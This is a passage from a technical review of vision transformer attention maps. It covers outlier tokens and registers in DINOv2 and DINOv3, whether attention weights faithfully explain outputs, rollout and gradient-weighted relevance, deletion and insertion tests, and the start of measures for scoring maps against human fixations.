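Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated these tests in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* and got the same pattern for DINOv2-g. They also found high norms in some small models, including OpenCLIP-B, but not in the small and base DINOv2 models. Bright spots in the attention maps didn't always have high norms. In DINOv2-L, the attention map had a dominant spot where the final norms looked normal.

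### What one outlier does to a softmax row

The weights in a softmax row must sum to 1, so a single outlier can darken the rest of the map. Suppose a row covers 256 patches, leaving out the class token's own entry, and 15 patches on a dog score 2 while the 241 background patches score 0. The exponentials add up to 15 × 7.39 + 241 = 351.8. If one background patch becomes an outlier with a score of 7, its exponential is 1,096.6 and the total rises to 1,447.5.

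| | Weight before | Weight after | Brightness before (0–255) | Brightness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each dog patch | 2.10% | 0.51% | 255 | 2 |
| Each ordinary background patch | 0.28% | 0.07% | 35 | 0 |
| The outlier | 0.28% | 75.8% | 35 | 255 |

Each dog patch still has 7.4 times the weight of a background patch, but on a linear colour scale both look black. If this row were used as a fixation map, it would predict that three quarters of all fixations land on one piece of background.

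Deleting the outlier's entry and rescaling the rest restores the relative weights of the other patches. This has to happen in each head before averaging, or a head with an outlier will count for too little in the average.

The average in real photographs is milder than this invented row. In *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026) measured DINOv2-L on 100 photographs. Background patches that received more last-layer attention than any object patch together took 28.6% of the class token's attention, while all the object patches took 41.5%.

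### Registers

To remove the artefacts, Darcet and colleagues add extra tokens, called registers, to the sequence of patch tokens. Each register has a learned starting value that is the same for every image, and takes part in every attention layer. Because the network can store global information in the registers, it is less likely to overwrite patch tokens. The model discards the registers at the output.

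"Vision Transformers Need Registers" compares DINOv2's ViT-L trained with and without four registers on the same data. With registers, the high norms moved from the patches to the registers. One register was enough to clear the visible spots from the attention maps, and four added less than 2% to the computation. ImageNet accuracy rose from 84.3% to 84.8% and the ADE20K segmentation score from 46.6 to 47.9. Object discovery with LOST improved far more, from 35.3% to 55.4% on VOC 2007, though the original DINO still did better. But OpenCLIP's LOST score fell slightly with registers, from 38.8% to 37.1%.

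A linear model could correctly predict the position of ordinary patches 66.3% of the time without registers and 65.8% with them, so registers seem to repair the outlier positions while barely changing the rest. Baxevanakis and colleagues measured accuracy gains of 0.4 to 0.7 points in the released DINOv2 models at all four sizes.

### Repairs without full retraining

Training a large model again just to add registers is expensive. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, found a way to add one to a finished model. In DINOv2-L, the outliers appear right after the two-layer network in layer 17, where fewer than 25 of its hidden units (neurons) are extremely active at the outlier positions. The method works like this:

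1. Run a set of images through the model and find the neurons with the highest average activation at outlier positions, in the layers up to the one where outliers appear. For DINOv2-L, Jiang and colleagues took 45.
2. Append one extra token to the input, filled with zeros.
3. During each run, copy each chosen neuron's highest activation into the extra token and set that neuron to zero everywhere else.

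The outlier then forms in the extra token, outside the image. Jiang and colleagues could also move outliers to any patches they chose, even arranging them in a heart shape. Random neurons didn't have this effect, which is good evidence that the chosen neurons control where outliers form. With the test-time register, DINOv2-L's LOST score on VOC 2007 rose from 32.2% to 53.8%, close to the 56.2% of the model trained with registers. ImageNet accuracy stayed at 86.3%.

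Ma and colleagues block patch tokens from attending to the class token, which they regard as the source of the artefacts. The simplest version only masks those attention weights at inference. A second version, "surgery", also uses 500 images to find directions in the value vectors that carry class-token content, and subtracts them from the patch tokens. A third fine-tunes the network with a penalty on extreme patch-to-class attention.

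They then tested the attention maps directly, using the same overlap measure as Nozawa and colleagues on 4,276 ImageNet images:

| Overlap, % | DINOv2 ViT-L | DINOv2 ViT-g |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 55.2 | 47.4 |
| Trained registers | 52.0 | 61.4 |
| Test-time register | 64.6 | 50.5 |
| Masking only | 59.3 | 59.9 |
| Surgery | 61.3 | 68.3 |
| Fine-tuning | 64.8 | – |

Without repair, the larger model has the worse map. Trained registers help it a lot but lower the score of ViT-L, so a map can evidently look cleaner and still match objects less well. The drop is probably not a fluke, because Jiang and colleagues also found, on the same images, that ViT-L scored lower with trained registers (33.9%) than without repair (38.3%). However, their test-time register gained only 0.6 points there, compared with 9.4 in Ma and colleagues' test, so the size of these gains depends heavily on the set-up.

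### DINOv3

High-norm patches reappeared when Siméoni and colleagues scaled the recipe to the 7-billion-parameter DINOv3 without registers. They compared three remedies after 150,000 training steps. Adding four registers removed the outliers. A learned extra key and value in each attention layer left some outliers, and a learned vector added to the attention output removed the clear outliers but raised norms overall. Registers gave the best ImageNet accuracy (86.6%, against 86.4% with no remedy), though the ADE20K score fell from 53.2 to 53.0. All released DINOv3 vision transformers therefore include registers.

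Those registers receive a substantial share of the attention. *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (Parodi, Matelsky and Segado, 2026) found that, in the small models, 17.9% of the class token's last-layer attention goes to registers in DINOv2 and 29.1% in DINOv3. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) reports that registers receive nearly all the attention across layers in the giant DINOv2. Rescaling the patch weights to sum to 1 hides the registers' share, so a clean-looking map may describe only a small part of the class token's attention.

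Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, tested whether that matters by letting the last layer's class token attend only to patches or only to registers. In the small and base DINOv2 models, patches alone reproduced the normal output almost perfectly. In the giant model, registers alone came closer than patches alone. For one photograph with a clean map, the output from patches alone had a cosine similarity of −0.009 with the normal output, so the two were unrelated.

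### Where the explanations differ

Darcet and colleagues hypothesise that large, well-trained networks detect redundant patches and use their tokens to store and retrieve global information. Wang et al. (2024) argue in *SINDER* that the defects depend on the network's weights rather than on the image. They approximated each layer by a linear map and found that the defective tokens point in the direction this map amplifies most. They also found that these tokens are similar across a whole dataset, which would be unexpected if they stored information about each particular image.

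Lappe and Giese offer a way to reconcile the two. The giant model's highest-norm register has an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 between images, but almost all of that similarity comes from a few dimensions with very large values. Layer normalisation shrinks those values before attention, so the other dimensions can still carry information about the image.

It is less clear whether the network needs that information. When Parodi and colleagues swapped registers between images, performance on classification, matching and segmentation fell by at most about one point. Jiang and colleagues silenced the outlier neurons in OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16, which cut ImageNet accuracy from 71.3% to 55.6%. Adding a constant key and value to each head then restored it to 71.3%. In these models, something has to absorb attention, but its content hardly matters. However, Parodi and colleagues tested only small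 and base models, and Lappe and Giese's results suggest that the content matters more in the large ones, where DINOv2's outliers occur.

Accounts of the origin also differ. In DINOv2-L, Ma and colleagues found that the patches that later become outliers first attend strongly to the class token, around layers 13 to 15. Their norms jump around layer 17, and the class token begins to attend more to them around layers 18 to 20. This fits with the neurons that Jiang and colleagues identified in layer 17, which could amplify what the patches have already picked up. Blocking the patches' early attention to the class token cut the average outlier norm from 523 to 124, which is still well above that of ordinary patches, which stayed near 50. This early attention is therefore a major cause of the outliers, but probably not the only one.

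Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, regard high norms as a late symptom of "lazy aggregation", in which the network spreads the object's meaning into background patches. They attribute this to training on whole-image targets, which don't specify where the evidence should be, and to the large number of background patches. They measured how often the patch most similar to the class token lies inside the object's box. For a supervised transformer, it did so in 42.7% of cases, and in 41.5% after registers were added. DINO, which has no high-norm tokens, scored 45.3%, compared with 68.4% for a supervised convolutional network. This test measures similarity between tokens, not attention, so it doesn't contradict the cleaner maps, but it suggests that removing the outliers leaves a broader problem in place.

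### Checking a model for artefacts

The following routine takes a few hundred images and no training:

1. Plot a histogram of patch-token norms before the final layer normalisation, at both the last and the second-to-last layer. In DINOv2-L the norms drop sharply in the last layer, which may be why Baxevanakis and colleagues saw so few outliers there. A second cluster or a long tail is a warning sign. The cutoff has to suit the model: Jiang and colleagues used 150 for DINOv2-L and 75 for OpenCLIP.
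2. Lay the norms out as a grid beside the attention map. An isolated bright patch in sky, wall or water that appears in both is almost certainly an outlier. If it appears only in the attention map, it may still be an artefact.
3. For each head, record the share of attention held by the brightest patch. Then redraw the map with the colour scale capped at the 98th percentile, to see whether a sensible map lies underneath.
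4. Run the matching checkpoint with registers on the same images at the same resolution. A spot that disappears was probably an artefact, though the two checkpoints come from separate training runs and will differ in other ways too.
5. Check that the code dropped the register entries. If it didn't, four registers appear in the top-left corner of the map and every patch shifts by four places.

### If only the patch features matter

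The outliers are also in the input to any readout trained on patch features, such as one that predicts fixations from frozen DINOv2, even if no attention map is ever drawn. At those positions the readout gets a summary of the whole image instead of a description of the patch, so it may predict a fixation on empty sky because the token there resembles an aircraft. A trained readout can probably learn to partly discount the outliers, which would explain why registers add only about one point on ADE20K but 20 on LOST, which has no trained part.

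Masking the outliers afterwards doesn't restore the lost content. *Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) makes this point about image generators that learn from such features, and warns that ignoring those positions in training may weaken local detail further. A checkpoint with registers is the safer choice for the large and giant DINOv2 models, but it matters less for the small and base models.

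Registers have to stay in the network even if the readout doesn't use them. When Parodi and colleagues set them to zero in the small DINOv3, its segmentation score fell from 78.5% to 47.6%. Replacing them with their average values gave 78.6%, so the drop came from the zeros, which were unlike the values the network was trained with.

DINOv3 also has another kind of outlier. Siméoni and colleagues found that a few feature dimensions have huge values in every patch of every image, and that these values grow with depth. The outliers don't show up in a histogram of token norms because they affect all patches alike. For last-layer features, Siméoni and colleagues recommend applying the model's final layer normalisation. For earlier layers, where that normalisation can reduce performance, they suggest batch normalisation or principal component analysis. A fixation predictor that combines several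 layers needs these corrections, or a few uninformative dimensions may dominate its input.

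## Testing whether an attention map explains the model's output

Removing outlier tokens makes an attention map cleaner, but the map can still be unfaithful, meaning that it highlights patches that hardly affect the output. Before vision transformers existed, researchers working on text argued over whether attention weights are faithful. Part of their disagreement was about what counts as an explanation.

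### The dispute over text models

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied models that classify texts or answer questions about them. In their main set-up, a recurrent network reads the text in both directions and produces one vector per word. A single attention layer gives each vector a weight, and the output depends on the weighted sum. If the model rates a film review as negative and the word "waste" has a large weight, the weight alone does not show that "waste" caused the rating.

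"Attention Is Not Explanation" compares attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient of the output and the effect of leaving the word out, on the assumption that weights which explain an output should agree with such measures. It compares the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews, τ was about 0.37 for gradients and 0.30 for leaving words out. On newsgroup posts, it never exceeded 0.14. Replacing the recurrent network with one that processes each word separately raised the agreement with gradients on film reviews to about 0.65. This suggests that attention becomes a poorer guide once each vector also contains information from other words.

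If attention weights explain an output, changing them should change the output. Jain and Wallace tested this by changing only the weights in a model. Shuffling them at random often made little difference to the output, even when one word had held a large weight. For each text, they then searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. For many texts, the difference was close to the maximum possible. In the film review, they could move the attention from "waste" to "was" and get the same rating. The main exception was a model that detects diabetes in hospital records. For patients it judged diabetic, changing the weights did change the output, probably because a few words are decisive.

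Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but objected to the altered weights. A trained component computes the weights, so setting them by hand for each text separately may produce combinations that no trained model ever would. They also argued that finding a second explanation doesn't make the first one false. An average film review has 179 words, and a classifier that reduces them to a single number by a weighted sum can reach that number with many different sets of weights.

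Wiegreffe and Pinter first set all attention weights equal. On two news datasets, this lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy) by less than 0.01, so they dropped those datasets because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They also retrained the model from eight random starting points to measure how much the weights normally vary. The weights varied little for short film-review sentences but a lot for patients without diabetes, which makes the altered weights for those patients less impressive.

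Next they trained an adversary model to reproduce the original outputs with different attention weights. This is harder than altering the weights text by text, because one set of parameters has to work for every text. The adversary succeeded, though its weights were less extreme than Jain and Wallace's. On film reviews it scored 0.906 and the original model scored 0.902, while their attention weights differed by more than half the maximum possible amount.

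Finally, they gave fixed attention weights to a simple network that processes each word without its neighbours. If the weights identify useful words, they should help this network too:

| Source of the weights (F1 score) | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short reviews | Long reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
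| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights performed better than those the simple network learned, and the adversary's weights performed much worse on three of the four datasets. Trained attention therefore contains information about which words matter for the task.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, because they use "explanation" differently. Jain and Wallace want a faithful explanation, one that identifies the words responsible for the output. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that many researchers only want a plausible explanation, one that people find convincing. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) notes that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful, or the reverse. Wiegreffe and Pinter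 warn against treating attention as the one true account of a decision, and the results from their adversary support Jain and Wallace on faithfulness. Wiegreffe and Pinter's test with the simple network shows that the weights are useful, but a word can be useful for the task without having determined a particular output.

### How much carries over to images

A vision transformer has several attention layers in sequence, so changing the weights in an early layer also changes the tokens, and therefore the weights, in every later layer. The closest match to Jain and Wallace's set-up is the class token's row of attention weights in the last layer. By then the patch tokens contain information from elsewhere in the image, just as the recurrent network's vectors contain information from other words, so the same worry applies.

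Their numbers are harder to apply to vision transformers. Most of their tasks have two possible answers, and Wiegreffe and Pinter note that the weights were harder to manipulate in a question-answering task with many answers. Alternative weights may therefore be harder to find for an ImageNet classifier with 1,000 categories. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) describes later work in which how well attention explains a model's output depends heavily on the task, even among text tasks.

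Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tested a model much more like a vision transformer, with six layers and a class token. It predicted whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They replaced each word with a blank, recorded the change in the output, and compared the result with the class token's attention. The average rank correlation was 0.69 in the first layer, −0.11 in the third and 0.29 in the last. Attention in the last layer, the layer most DINO heatmaps show, was therefore only a weak guide to which words affected the output.

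### Why a weight is not a contribution

In each layer, attention updates the class token *z*<sub>0</sub> as follows:

$$z_0 \leftarrow z_0 + \sum_h \sum_j A^{(h)}_{0j}\,u^{(h)}_j, \qquad u^{(h)}_j = v^{(h)}_j W^{(h)}_O$$

Here *h* indexes the heads and *j* the tokens. The projected value vector *u* is token *j*'s value vector in head *h*, multiplied by that head's part of the output matrix to give it the full length of a token vector.

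Suppose one head gives two patches weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and their projected value vectors have lengths 0.1 and 1.0. The patches then contribute vectors of length 0.07 and 0.30. The heatmap makes the first patch more than twice as bright as the second, although the second contributes a vector over four times as long. *Order in the Court* (2021), a comparison of explanation methods for text, lists a correction by Kobayashi and colleagues that accounts for these vectors' lengths.

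A contribution's length isn't enough either, because its direction also matters. If a classifier's score for "dog" increases along some direction, a contribution of length 0.30 raises the score when it points in that direction, lowers it when it points the opposite way, and doesn't change it when it is at right angles. The attention weight is positive in all three cases.

The update also adds to what the class token already contains. If the token collected information about a dog's face in layer 8, its attention to the face in layer 12 may be weak. The face will then be dark in the last-layer map even though the output depends on it. This matters for DINO in particular, because the standard linear classifier for its features can take the class token from each of the last four layers. Dallain and colleagues used this version, so a last-layer map of their model shows attention in only one of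 the four layers that supplied the classifier's input.

After attention, a two-layer network in each layer transforms the class token again, and the final classifier may not use all the information left in the token. For reasons like these, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI classifiers, describes raw attention as only a partial view of how information moves through the network.

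### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema's attention rollout addresses one of these problems, the mixing of information in earlier layers. It averages each layer's attention over the heads, adds an identity matrix to represent the part of each token that the layer carries over unchanged, and multiplies the layers together:

$$\hat{A}^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bar{A}^{(l)} + \tfrac{1}{2}I, \qquad R^{(l)} = \hat{A}^{(l)}R^{(l-1)}, \qquad R^{(0)} = I$$

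The class token's row of the final *R* estimates how much of each input token has reached it. For an invented example with two layers and three tokens, let the first layer's average attention be:

| Layer 1, from → to | Class token | Patch 1 | Patch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class token | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Patch 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Patch 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Halving every entry and adding 0.5 on the diagonal gives

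$$\hat{A}^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.60 & 0.10 & 0.30 \\ 0.05 & 0.55 & 0.40 \\ 0.05 & 0.05 & 0.90 \end{pmatrix}$$

In the second layer, let the class token's attention be (0.2, 0.5, 0.3). The same adjustment turns this into (0.60, 0.25, 0.15). The other two rows of the second layer don't affect the class token, so only one multiplication remains:

$$0.60\,(0.60,\,0.10,\,0.30) + 0.25\,(0.05,\,0.55,\,0.40) + 0.15\,(0.05,\,0.05,\,0.90) = (0.380,\,0.205,\,0.415)$$

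The raw map from the last layer gives patch 1 more weight than patch 2 (0.5 to 0.3), but rollout reverses the order, with 0.415 for patch 2 and 0.205 for patch 1, because patch 1 had already taken in much of patch 2's content. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) explains rollout as a sum over paths. Patch 2's total is the sum of 0.180 through the class token, 0.100 through patch 1 and 0.135 through patch 2 itself. In a model with registers, the register entries have to stay in the matrices until the multiplication is done, since some paths run through them.

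On the verb task, rollout's correlation with the blanking test was 0.71 in the last layer, compared with 0.29 for raw attention. But on a sentiment model, both methods' last-layer maps barely correlated with gradients (0.13 and 0.09). Rollout ignores the value vectors and the two-layer networks, and it assumes that attention and the token carried over from the previous layer always count equally. It also gives the same map for every class. Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the attention weights as pipe capacities and finds the largest possible flow. It did as well as rollout or slightly better, but it is much slower.

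### Gradient-weighted relevance

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, start from the output instead. One chooses a class *t* with score *y<sub>t</sub>* and computes two quantities for every attention weight. The gradient measures how much the score would change if the weight increased slightly. The relevance comes from a backward pass that begins with a total of 1 at the chosen class and divides it among the inputs of each layer according to their contributions. The method multiplies the two, discards negative products, averages over the *H* heads and combines the layers as rollout does:

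$$\tilde{A}^{(l)} = I + \frac{1}{H}\sum_h \left(\nabla A_h^{(l)} \odot R_h^{(l)}\right)^+, \qquad C = \tilde{A}^{(L)}\cdots\tilde{A}^{(1)}$$

Here ⊙ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication, ∇*A* is the gradient of *y<sub>t</sub>* with respect to the attention weights, and *R<sub>h</sub>* is now the relevance of head *h*'s weights. The class token's row of *C* is the explanation map.

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, replaced the relevance with the attention weight itself, which makes the method much easier to program:

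$$\bar{A} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_h \left(\nabla A_h \odot A_h\right)^+, \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}R$$

This version deals with the value vectors automatically. Since the update to token *i* is a sum of terms *A<sub>ij</sub>u<sub>j</sub>*, the chain rule gives

$$A_{ij}\frac{\partial y_t}{\partial A_{ij}} = A_{ij}\,(g_i \cdot u_j)$$

where *g<sub>i</sub>* is the gradient of the class score with respect to that update. In the earlier example, suppose that *g<sub>i</sub>* has length 1 and that both value vectors point along it. The products are then 0.07 and 0.30, which puts the two patches in the right order. If the second vector points the opposite way, its product is −0.30 and the method sets it to zero. Another class has another *g<sub>i</sub>*, and so another map.

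The main weakness is that a gradient describes small changes, so it may predict badly what happens when a whole patch is removed. Discarding negative products also hides the patches that count against the class.

### Deletion and insertion tests

The standard test of a map's faithfulness is to remove patches and see what happens. A deletion test ranks the patches by the map, removes them from the highest to the lowest, and records the model's probability for its original class *c*. The score is the area under the resulting curve:

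$$\text{Deletion} = \int_0^1 P(c \mid x \text{ without its top fraction } f)\,df$$

In a deletion test, a low area under the curve is good because the probability fell early. An insertion test starts from an empty or blurred image and adds the patches in the same order, so a high area is good. Some papers also delete the lowest-ranked patches first, in which case a high area is good. Readers need to check the order before comparing papers, since *DAVE* (2026) treats a higher area under its deletion curves as better.

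Chefer and colleagues ran deletion in both directions on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with a ViT-B/16 trained on labels. They measured accuracy instead of probability, while removing 10% to 90% of the pixels:

| Area under the accuracy curve, % | Highest first (lower is better) | Lowest first (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, last layer | 24.0 | 45.6 |
| Attention rollout | 20.1 | 53.1 |
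| Grad-CAM | 34.1 | 41.5 |
| Gradient-weighted relevance, last layer only | 18.0 | 52.4 |
| Gradient-weighted relevance, all layers | 17.0 | 54.2 |

Grad-CAM, a method from convolutional networks, weights feature maps by the gradient of the class score. Raw attention outperformed an adaptation of it for transformers, so raw attention has some value as an explanation. Most of the improvement over raw attention came from weighting the last layer's attention by gradients and relevance, and combining all the layers added only a little.

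### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Rollout also does worse than class-specific methods in newer comparisons. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) removed the 196 patches one at a time and scored each map by the area under the deletion curve when the lowest-ranked patches were removed first, minus the area when the highest-ranked were removed first. On ImageNet, rollout scored 0.27, a relevance method 0.34 and the paper's own BiCAM 0.38. The gap was much larger on a two-class test with VOC photographs, where rollout scored 0.15 and BiCAM 0.46. Rollout may do badly there because it can't give the two classes different maps.

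*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 explanation methods on eight networks. On ViT-B/16, rollout was the least sensitive to small changes in the image. However, its brightest pixel fell inside the object's bounding box in only 64% of images, compared with 61% for a random point and 93% for Grad-CAM. Stability alone is weak evidence for a method, since a fixed blob in the middle of every image would be perfectly stable. The faithfulness measure they relied on, which correlates a map's values with changes in the output, barely distinguished the methods.

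Rollout does score better in some settings. *TransUNet-GradCAM* (2025) found it slightly more faithful than Grad-CAM on a network that outlines foot ulcers, although Grad-CAM placed more of its map on the wound. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (Jia, Zhao and Li, 2026) tested classifiers of defects on silicon wafers. A small vision transformer with rollout had a deletion score of 0.21, where lower is better, compared with 0.43 to 0.53 for three other networks with Grad-CAM. But RISE, which needs no access to the network's internals, scored about 0.1 on all four. RISE shows the model thousands of randomly masked copies of the image and averages the masks, weighted by the model's output for each. It is slow, but it is a good reference for judging maps from faster methods.

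All these networks, unlike DINO, were trained for a labelled task. Their results are therefore evidence about the methods, but they don't show how faithful DINO's own maps are.

### How the tests can mislead

A half-masked photograph is unlike anything in most training sets, so the output may change because grey holes are unfamiliar input rather than because the hidden content mattered. Scattered holes may also change the output more than one compact hole of the same total area, in which case the score depends partly on the map's shape.

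The results depend heavily on what fills the removed pixels. When Jia and colleagues used a blurred version of the image instead of zeros, the ranking of their networks reversed. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) tested nine fillings on a vision transformer, with 6,000 explanations, and found that deletion rankings depended too much on the filling to be reliable. Insertion rankings were somewhat more stable. With a vision transformer, one can also drop the patch tokens instead of filling them, but a shortened list of tokens with gaps is itself unusual input.

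Redundancy causes a different problem, because deletion mostly tests whether a region is necessary and insertion mostly tests whether it is sufficient. Suppose a classifier can recognise a dog from either its head or its tail, so that removing only one of them changes nothing. A map that ranks the head first and the tail last will do badly in a deletion test, although it is right about the head, because the classifier still recognises the dog until the tail is removed. The same map will do well in an insertion test, although it ranks the tail last, because the head alone is enough to produce the right answer.

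Interpreting a score requires two more comparisons. ImageNet objects tend to be near the middle, so ranking patches by their distance from the centre can do well without any information about the model. A model that starts out less confident also has a lower deletion curve for any map. In the wafer study, the vision transformer was also the least accurate network, but the similar RISE scores suggest that this wasn't the main reason for its lead.

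Another test is to randomise the network's trained weights, usually starting from the output end, and compute the map again. If the map hardly changes, it mostly reflects the image or the architecture instead of what the network learned. The result depends on how the maps are compared, because even random weights score fairly well on a lenient measure such as Caron and colleagues' overlap test. A map can also change completely and still fail to explain the model's output, so passing the randomisation test is only weak evidence that it does.

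For DINO, the most revealing version of this test randomises only the classifier on top. The classifier's outputs become meaningless, but the attention map stays the same because the network computes it before the classifier runs. Rollout has the same defect, but gradient-weighted relevance does not, because it starts from the classifier's score.

### Dallain and colleagues: choosing what a classifier sees

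Dallain and colleagues' experiment is a kind of insertion test, with square regions in place of single patches. They passed each ImageNet validation image through DINO at 224 × 224 pixels and took the class token's last-layer attention, using the maximum over heads. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. Find the brightest patch in the map and keep a square of patch tokens around it, either 3 × 3 or 5 × 5.
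2. Classify the image from the kept tokens alone, using DINO and its published linear classifier.
3. Set the chosen area of the map to a negative value, so that the next choice falls elsewhere.
4. Repeat until there are ten regions, adding each one to those already kept.

The control selects regions at random. Accuracy rises with each region in both conditions, but much more steeply over the first few with attention. The attention curve then flattens, and random selection slowly catches up as it uncovers more of the image. With 5 × 5 regions, accuracy comes close to its full-image level after a few steps. Attention recovered most of the full-image accuracy from less than half of the pixels, but recovering the rest required nearly the whole image. The attention-guided regions overlap more often and reveal fewer patches than random ones, so the advantage doesn't come from showing more of the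 image.

Accuracy also depends on which layer the map comes from. Maps from the first layer did worse than random selection, while those from the second did better. Accuracy rose sharply after the third layer, to nearly the level of the last. It was only slightly lower when Dallain and colleagues computed the map from a 128-pixel copy of the image, which gives a coarser 8 × 8 grid.

They then replaced DINO's map with two models of human gaze. GBVS is a classical model that works from features such as colour and contrast, and UNISAL is a deep network trained on recorded gaze. This comparison used 10,000 images, ten from each category, at 288 × 384 pixels. At every step, accuracy was about five percentage points higher with DINO's regions than with those from either gaze model. GBVS started below UNISAL and caught up after the sixth region.

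DINO has three advantages in this comparison. The classifier uses DINO's own features, DINO was trained on ImageNet, and its regions covered more of the image than those of UNISAL, whose later regions stayed close to its first. But Dallain and colleagues did use the best available setting for UNISAL.

A second classifier, the convolutional network ResNet-50, removed the advantage of shared features. Each method gave it a single crop of 48 × 48 pixels, or 2.1% of the image, which removed the advantage of greater coverage. DINO's crops gave the highest accuracy, followed in order by crops from UNISAL, the centre of the image, GBVS and a random location. The centre crop is an essential baseline because GBVS would have looked successful if compared only with random crops.

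### Informative regions are not an explanation

The ResNet-50 result is good evidence that DINO's attention finds informative regions in general, but it does little to explain why DINO's classifier reached a particular decision. ResNet-50 shares no weights with DINO, so a map that helps it must reflect something about the image, such as the location of the main object. UNISAL's maps also help DINO's classifier, although UNISAL is a model of human gaze and doesn't explain DINO's decisions.

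The experiment also measures accuracy against the correct label, whereas an explanation has to account for the model's actual output, even when that output is wrong. Suppose DINO's classifier labels a photograph of a person walking a dog as "park" because of the trees. A crop of the dog may produce the correct label "dog", which counts as a success for the map even though it doesn't explain why the model's output was "park".

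Some images were misclassified in full but classified correctly from the selected regions. More images were classified correctly in at least one of the ten steps than from the full image. Part of this difference is noise, because ten attempts allow more lucky guesses and most of these images were classified correctly in only a few steps. But when the selected regions lead to the correct label and the full image doesn't, those regions can't account for the error on the full image.

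Wiegreffe and Pinter's simple network supports a similar conclusion about text. In both experiments, attention from one model helps another model do the task, so the attention contains useful information. Testing faithfulness would instead require removing the attended regions from the full image and measuring whether the score of the class the model originally predicted falls more than when other regions of the same size are removed.

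### What could a DINO map explain?

Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, define an attribution method as a function of three things: a model, an image and a target class. It gives each location a score for its contribution to the evidence for that class. Since DINO has no named classes, one first has to choose a number that depends on its output and explain that instead:

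| Number to explain | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Score of a class in a classifier trained on DINO's features | Why did the classifier choose "dog"? |
| Cosine similarity between the class tokens of two images | Why does DINO treat these photographs as alike? |
| Score of one unnamed category in DINO's projection head | What leads to this category during training? |
| Distance the class token moves when a patch disappears | Which patches affect the summary of the image at all? |

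The first three can serve as *y<sub>t</sub>* in gradient-weighted relevance, and deletion tests work for all four. The results will often differ from one number to another. Two photographs may be similar because of their grass, while a classifier labels both by their dogs. The attention map is the same for every number, so it can't faithfully explain all of them unless they depend on the same patches.

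The last row comes closest to what people usually expect from a DINO heatmap, because it requires no class. With *f*(*x*) for the final class token and *x*<sub>−*j*</sub> for the image without patch *j*, the importance of the patch is

$$I_j = \left\| f(x) - f(x_{-j}) \right\|$$

Removing one patch at a time from a 14 × 14 grid takes 197 runs of the network, one for the full image and one for each missing patch. The redundancy problem affects this test, and removing larger groups of patches only partly helps. But if the attention map ranks the patches very differently from *I*, it is a poor guide to which patches affected the class token on that image.

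What the map does show, without any further test, is how the class token divided its attention among the final layer's inputs. To turn this into a claim about a decision, one could proceed as follows:

1. State the output to be explained, such as the classifier's score for "dog lead".
2. Rank the patches by attention, by gradient-weighted relevance, by distance from the centre and at random.
3. Remove the same number of patches under each ranking and record the drop in that score, on each image separately.
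4. Repeat with a different filling, or by dropping tokens, and discard any conclusion that depends on the choice.
5. Repeat for another class in the same image, such as "park".

If the attention ranking beats the centre and random rankings for "dog lead" but not for "park", the map probably highlights the main object, which the classifier happened to use for one of the two outputs.

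## Scoring a map against human fixations

To test how well an attention map predicts where people look, rather than how well it explains the model, researchers compare it with recorded fixations. A fixation is a point, while a map has a value for every pixel. Researchers commonly use seven measures, each of which reduces the comparison to one number, and the same map can score well on one and badly on another.

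An invented image with four cells is enough to work through all seven. A model predicts fixation probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 for cells one to four. On other images, people's fixations fell in the same cells with frequencies 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, which is the centre bias. On this image, people fixated cell one three times and cell two once.

### Measures that use the fixation points

The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well the map ranks fixated places above other places. Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge (2017), in *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy*, explain it as a choice between two locations, one fixated and one not, in which the map picks the location with the higher value. AUC is the share of correct choices, with ties counting half:

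$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{nM}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\Big([s(x_i) > s(u_j)] + \tfrac{1}{2}[s(x_i) = s(u_j)]\Big)$$

Here *s* is the map, the *x<sub>i</sub>* are the *n* fixations and the *u<sub>j</sub>* are *M* comparison locations. A square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. If all four cells serve as comparison locations, each of the three fixations in cell one has a higher map value than three cells and ties with its own, so it scores 3.5 out of 4. The fixation in cell two scores 2.5 out of 4. The AUC is (3 × 3.5 + 2.5)/16 = 0.81, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

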